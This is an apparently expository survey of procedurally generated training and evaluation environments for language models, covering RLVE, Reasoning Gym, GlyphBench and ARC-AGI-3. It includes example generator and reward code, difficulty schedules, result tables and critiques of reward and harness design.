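A coding agent can find a published fix only if somebody has already solved its task. When a program writes a new problem each time and checks the answer by rule, there is usually no earlier solution to leak. Procgen generated its game levels this way, and several builders of tasks for language models credit that line of work. *Reasoning Core* (2026), a collection of generated reasoning problems, names Procgen as a forerunner, and *TRON* (2026) cites procedural generation in reinforcement learning as a precedent for its 520 visual puzzle environments. Between them, the new suites also adopted separate seeds for testing, adjustable difficulty and Gym's loop of actions and observations.

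### A sorting task, step by step

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, describe 400 such environments, which they wrote by hand. Each consists of a question template, a generator that fills it in, a difficulty level $d$ and a verifier. One of them asks a model to sort a list of roughly $3 \times 1.1^d$ numbers, which is 3 at level 0, 8 at level 10 and 20 at level 20. In simplified form:

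```python
def make_problem(seed, d):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    n = round(3 * 1.1 ** d)
    numbers = [rng.randrange(100) for _ in range(n)]
    return numbers, f"Sort these numbers in ascending order: {numbers}"
```

def reward(numbers, answer):
    try:
        guess = [int(word) for word in answer.split()]
    except ValueError:
        return -1.0                      # not a list of numbers
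    if len(guess) != len(numbers):
        return -0.5
    hits = sum(g == t for g, t in zip(guess, sorted(numbers)))
    return (hits / len(numbers)) ** 10
```

The seed fixes the numbers, so anyone with the same code and seed can recreate the problem. The model can't run programs, so it has to sort the list in its written reasoning. The environment can easily check the answer by running a program.

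With ten numbers, one wrong entry reduces the reward to $0.9^{10} = 0.35$, and two swapped entries reduce it to 0.11. An empty answer loses points, unlike in τ-bench's refusal tasks. At level 0, a model that copies the question back earns more than it should, about 0.17 on average, because three different numbers are already in order one time in six. With six numbers, copying earns almost nothing.

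Many of the other verifiers check an answer against rules instead of a stored solution. In the Sudoku environment, any grid that obeys the rules gets full marks. For integration, the generator differentiates a function to create the problem, and the verifier differentiates the model's answer to check that it matches. This avoids the fault in the pylint coding task, whose tests accepted only one function name. But because the generator starts from a solution, every integral has a neat answer and every graph in the route-finding task contains a route. New seeds can't reveal that a model relies on this, just as new CoinRun levels couldn't reveal that agents ignored the coin.

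Partial credit is harder to justify when the task is to count something. If the correct count is 100, a model that estimates 95 without counting earns $0.95^{10} = 0.60$ of the full reward.

### Difficulty that follows the model

In RLVE's training, the model writes 16 answers to each problem and learns from how each one compares with the others. If all 16 earn the same reward, the problem teaches it nothing. Suppose an answer is simply right or wrong and the model is right with probability $p$. The chance that the group contains both kinds is

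$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that 16 independent attempts include both a success and a failure is almost 100% at $p = 0.5$ and 82% at $p = 0.9$, but only 15% at $p = 0.99$ or $p = 0.01$. Most of the computing time spent on problems that are much too easy or much too hard is therefore wasted.

RLVE starts each environment at level 0. Once the model has given at least 128 answers at the highest level reached and got 90% of them right, that level rises by one. New problems come from the four highest levels reached. Justesen and colleagues used a similar rule for game levels, though theirs also lowered the difficulty after a loss. After 400 training steps on 256 environments, the highest level reached ranged from 0 to 12 across environments, so in some of them the models had not got past the easiest problems.

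Zeng and colleagues compared adaptive difficulty with fixed ranges of difficulty on sorting and multiplication. With levels 0 to 1, learning stopped once the model had mastered them. With levels 0 to 100, few problems were of a suitable difficulty. In sorting, for example, a level-100 list would have about 41,000 numbers, but the model could write only 8,192 tokens (pieces of text). The range of 0 to 20 is a fairer comparison because it matched the levels in the test, and adaptive difficulty did as well or better. It also beat that range when the models trained on all 256 environments together.

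*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) describes a library of over 100 generators and verifiers, and reports a similar result on one task, spelling words backwards. A model that started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever it scored above 70% learned faster and reached a higher final score than one that trained on all lengths from the start.

### More problems or more kinds of problem

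One generator can supply almost unlimited problems, so Zeng and colleagues tested whether adding more generators still helps. They set aside 50 of the 400 environments and trained four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others, with only multiplication in the smallest collection. On 2,500 problems from the 50 held-out environments, every model scored higher after training on a larger collection. Zeng and colleagues cite Cobbe and colleagues, who had seen the same pattern with CoinRun levels.

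The researchers chose the held-out environments at random, and judging by their names, some closely resemble training environments. For example, `CountdownClose` and `MinimumSpanningTree` are held out, while `CountdownEqual` and `MinimumSpanningTreeCounting` are used for training. Holding out whole families of problems would be a stricter test.

The researchers also tested transfer to six existing benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logic. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original training data on all 400 environments. Its average score rose by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 hours of graphics-card time, while continuing with the original data for 3,600 hours added 0.49 points. This is good evidence that new kinds of problem help a model that has exhausted its old ones, but weaker evidence that generated problems are better than other fresh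 data. In a separate comparison that addresses the second point, another small model gained about 2 points more from RLVE than from 103,000 high-quality mathematics problems.

Reasoning Gym's transfer results are more uneven. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on some tasks in a category and tested it on another task in that category. Its score rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra, but only from 0 to 3.3% in games, which is fewer than two problems out of 50. Training on algorithmic tasks raised algebra scores from 23.8% to 52.9%, while training on algebra or games slightly lowered scores on abstract visual puzzles. On outside benchmarks, the same model gained 9.7 points on MATH and 0.5 points (standard error 1.2) on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Training also rewarded correct formatting, so some of the gains may come from models learning to write answers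 in a form the verifier can parse.

### GlyphBench: games drawn in text

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) contains 362 game tasks in nine families, including versions of Atari, Procgen and the dungeon game NetHack. A model receives each game as a grid of text characters with a legend and outputs the name of an action.

The researchers compared three observation formats on only one game, the survival game Craftax, and the format had a large effect on the reward. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward with the character grid, 3.7% with images and 0.3% with Craftax's original text, which lists the contents of each square by its coordinates. Two smaller models also did best with the grid. These results are averages over five episodes. The formats also contain different information, so changing the format partly changes the task, as with greyscale images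 on Atari. The grid comes with the player's absolute position, which the original text lacks, but uses the same symbol for grass and path.

The researchers also compared two harnesses. The basic one gives the model the rules and the conversation so far. The other adds a scratchpad, a list of landmarks and advice about the current floor of the game. GPT-5.6 Sol levelled off near 11% with the basic harness, however much reasoning it did, but reached 15.8% with the richer one at maximum effort. The smallest of the three models did better with the basic harness. Some of the advice covers things a new player would have to discover, such as that a lower floor is far richer in ore, so the improvement can't be credited to memory alone, as with Go-Explore's hand-made cells.

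Creus Castanyer and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 of the tasks. Its average return on new seeds of the same tasks rose from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1, though its average on the Procgen tasks stayed below zero. They also tested it on Reasoning Gym problems against copies of the model trained on 100 mathematics or 100 coding problems. None of the models had trained on the Reasoning Gym problems used in the test.

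| Training | Reasoning Gym accuracy, up to 32,768 output tokens |
|---|---:|
| None | 56.0% |
| 100 coding problems | 59.0% |
| 100 mathematics problems | 62.3% |
| 100 GlyphBench tasks | 63.5% |

The researchers conclude that training on games can improve reasoning more than training on mathematics or code, but their comparison does not separate the effect of subject from that of variety. The 100 game tasks generated new situations throughout training, while the mathematics and coding problems were fixed. At 1,024 attempts per update, 100 updates would give the model about 1,000 attempts at each fixed problem. The lead over mathematics is also only 1.2 points, from one training run of each kind.

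Like the time cap on Atari, the output limit can change the ranking. The model trained on mathematics beat the game-trained model at limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, but they were too close to separate at 16,000. At the highest limit, the untrained model ran out of tokens on 22.6% of its answers, and the game-trained model on 6.5%, so part of the game-trained model's improvement may come from finishing sooner. The researchers found no clear gains on mathematics competitions or SWE-bench.

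### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player sees a 64 × 64 grid and must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. It has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones (*Schema*, 2026). *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the public games only demonstrate the format. The hidden games are harder and deliberately different in kind, so tuning an agent on the public set should help little. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tests commercial models on the semi-private games through the developers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. It reserves the private games for its own competition.

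The score counts levels completed and how few actions the agent needed. Later levels count for more. In a game with $L$ levels, level $l$ has the weight $w_l = 2l/(L(L+1))$, so the weights add up to 1. An agent that completes the first $k$ levels gets

$$\text{score} = \min\Big(\sum_{l \le k} w_l e_l,\; \sum_{l \le k} w_l\Big)$$

The efficiency $e_l$ is $(h_l/a_l)^2$, capped at 1.15, where $a_l$ is the number of actions the agent takes on level $l$ and $h_l$ is the human baseline, the median among people who completed that level. In a game with six levels, an agent that completes every level in twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%. An agent that completes only the first three levels, in the baseline number of actions, scores $6/21$, or 29%.

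In September 2026, ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gave two sets of scores for the same model on the same semi-private games, one for each harness. The Standard harness is identical for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features, which keep the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condense long conversations.

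| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored higher with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without it at maximum effort. Atari had a mild version of this problem because the frame-stacking wrapper limits how far back an agent can see.

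Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued that the standard harness lowered its models' scores. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again every turn. It also dropped the oldest part of the record of play when the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has a stake in this result, but its explanation fits ARC Prize's later measurements.

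OpenAI says evaluations should use the same settings as its products. ARC Prize replies that a future general intelligence should manage with the minimal interface, and that companies can only be compared like for like on a shared interface. It now publishes both scores with labels, but readers still mix them up. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

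Outside researchers can't use the hidden games, so they publish results on the public ones. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after those games became public and may have been trained on them. Its prompts left out the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but a model could still recognise a game from its pictures or behaviour. A near-perfect score on the public games therefore doesn't show how an agent would do on the hidden ones.

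### What replaces sticky actions

A language model usually samples each token from its own probabilities, so two attempts at one task can differ. This randomness comes from the policy, so training can remove it. For example, a model that has memorised a 50-token answer and gives each correct token a probability of 0.999 reproduces the answer $0.999^{50}$, or 95%, of the time, and more training brings this closer to 100%. With sticky actions in Atari, the randomness comes from the environment. The emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's last action, and training can't change that.

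For a question with a single answer, the usual substitute is a new seed. This resembles Atari's random starts, which worked against memorising only if there were enough of them. Small generated problems can still be memorised, although Stojanovski and colleagues say that generating problems removes this concern because no two are identical. One RLVE task varies only a permutation of the numbers from 1 to $d+3$ at level $d$. There are 5,040 permutations at level 4 but only six at level 0, where a model can memorise every answer.

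In longer tasks, the environment responds to each action, and its responses are often fully predictable. ARC Prize says ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic. In GlyphBench, the same seed and actions reproduce an episode, including its random events. Both suites therefore rely on agents not having seen the test episodes.

ARC-AGI-3 also penalizes trial and error. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the 2025 preview used the number of actions only to break ties, and an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a game. Under the current formula, an agent that takes 5,000 actions on a level where the baseline is 50 gets 0.01% of that level's credit.

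A designer who wants randomness during the episode can make tools fail occasionally:

```python
class FlakyTool(gym.Wrapper):
    def __init__(self, env, p=0.1):
        super().__init__(env)
        self.p = p

    def step(self, call):
        if self.np_random.random() < self.p:
            return "Timed out. Nothing was changed.", 0.0, False, False, {}
        return self.env.step(call)
```

Unlike Sonic's one-frame delays, a failed call changes the best next action, because the agent has to notice the failure and try again. The wrapper should go inside any turn limit, so that failed calls count as turns.

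### Shared interfaces and versions

GlyphBench follows Gymnasium's convention for episodes and actions. An adapter for verifiers, a software library for training language models in environments, turns each episode into a conversation with a score. A reply that names no valid action uses up a turn. Gym standardised the environment and left the agent to the researcher. A language model also needs a harness to connect it to the environment, and the Craftax and ARC-AGI-3 results show that scores can't be compared unless researchers report the harness they used.

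Gym introduced version suffixes, but environments for language models don't use them consistently. RLVE's environments have names such as `Sorting` and `Sudoku`, with no version number. If somebody changed the 1.1 in the sorting formula to 1.2, a level-10 list would grow from 8 numbers to 19 under the same name. Even a change that looks harmless can alter the problems. If a generator draws one extra random number, every later draw shifts, so each seed produces a different problem and a held-out set defined by its seeds changes. Storing the test problems themselves prevents this.

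GlyphBench keeps the names of the 16 Procgen games but rewrites the games from scratch, with at most 512 steps per episode and returns between −1 and 1. Its scores therefore can't be compared with published Procgen scores.

### Checking against a policy that ignores the problem

RLVE and GlyphBench compare trained models with other models. Neither measures how well a policy could score without reading the problem, the test that revealed flaws in SMAC and τ-bench. For sorting, one such policy copies the input and gets 17% at level 0, which would be easy to report next to the model's score.

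A recent suite for simulated control tries to build this check into the reward. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, generate tasks whose best policy they know in advance. An action consists of $N$ numbers between 0 and 1, and the reward depends on the average distance $\delta$ between the agent's numbers and the best ones:

$$r = \max(0,\; 1 - 4\delta)$$

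A policy that always answers 0.5 earns some reward, although they say it would earn nothing because its average distance is 0.25, where the reward is zero. The formula applies at every step and cuts negative values to zero, so they don't cancel the positive ones. When $N = 1$, the constant policy is closer than 0.25 half the time and earns 0.5 on average on those steps, so it collects 25% of the maximum. At $N = 8$ it still collects about 8%. A designer can find this by running the constant policy before training anything, and can then subtract its score from the agent's.
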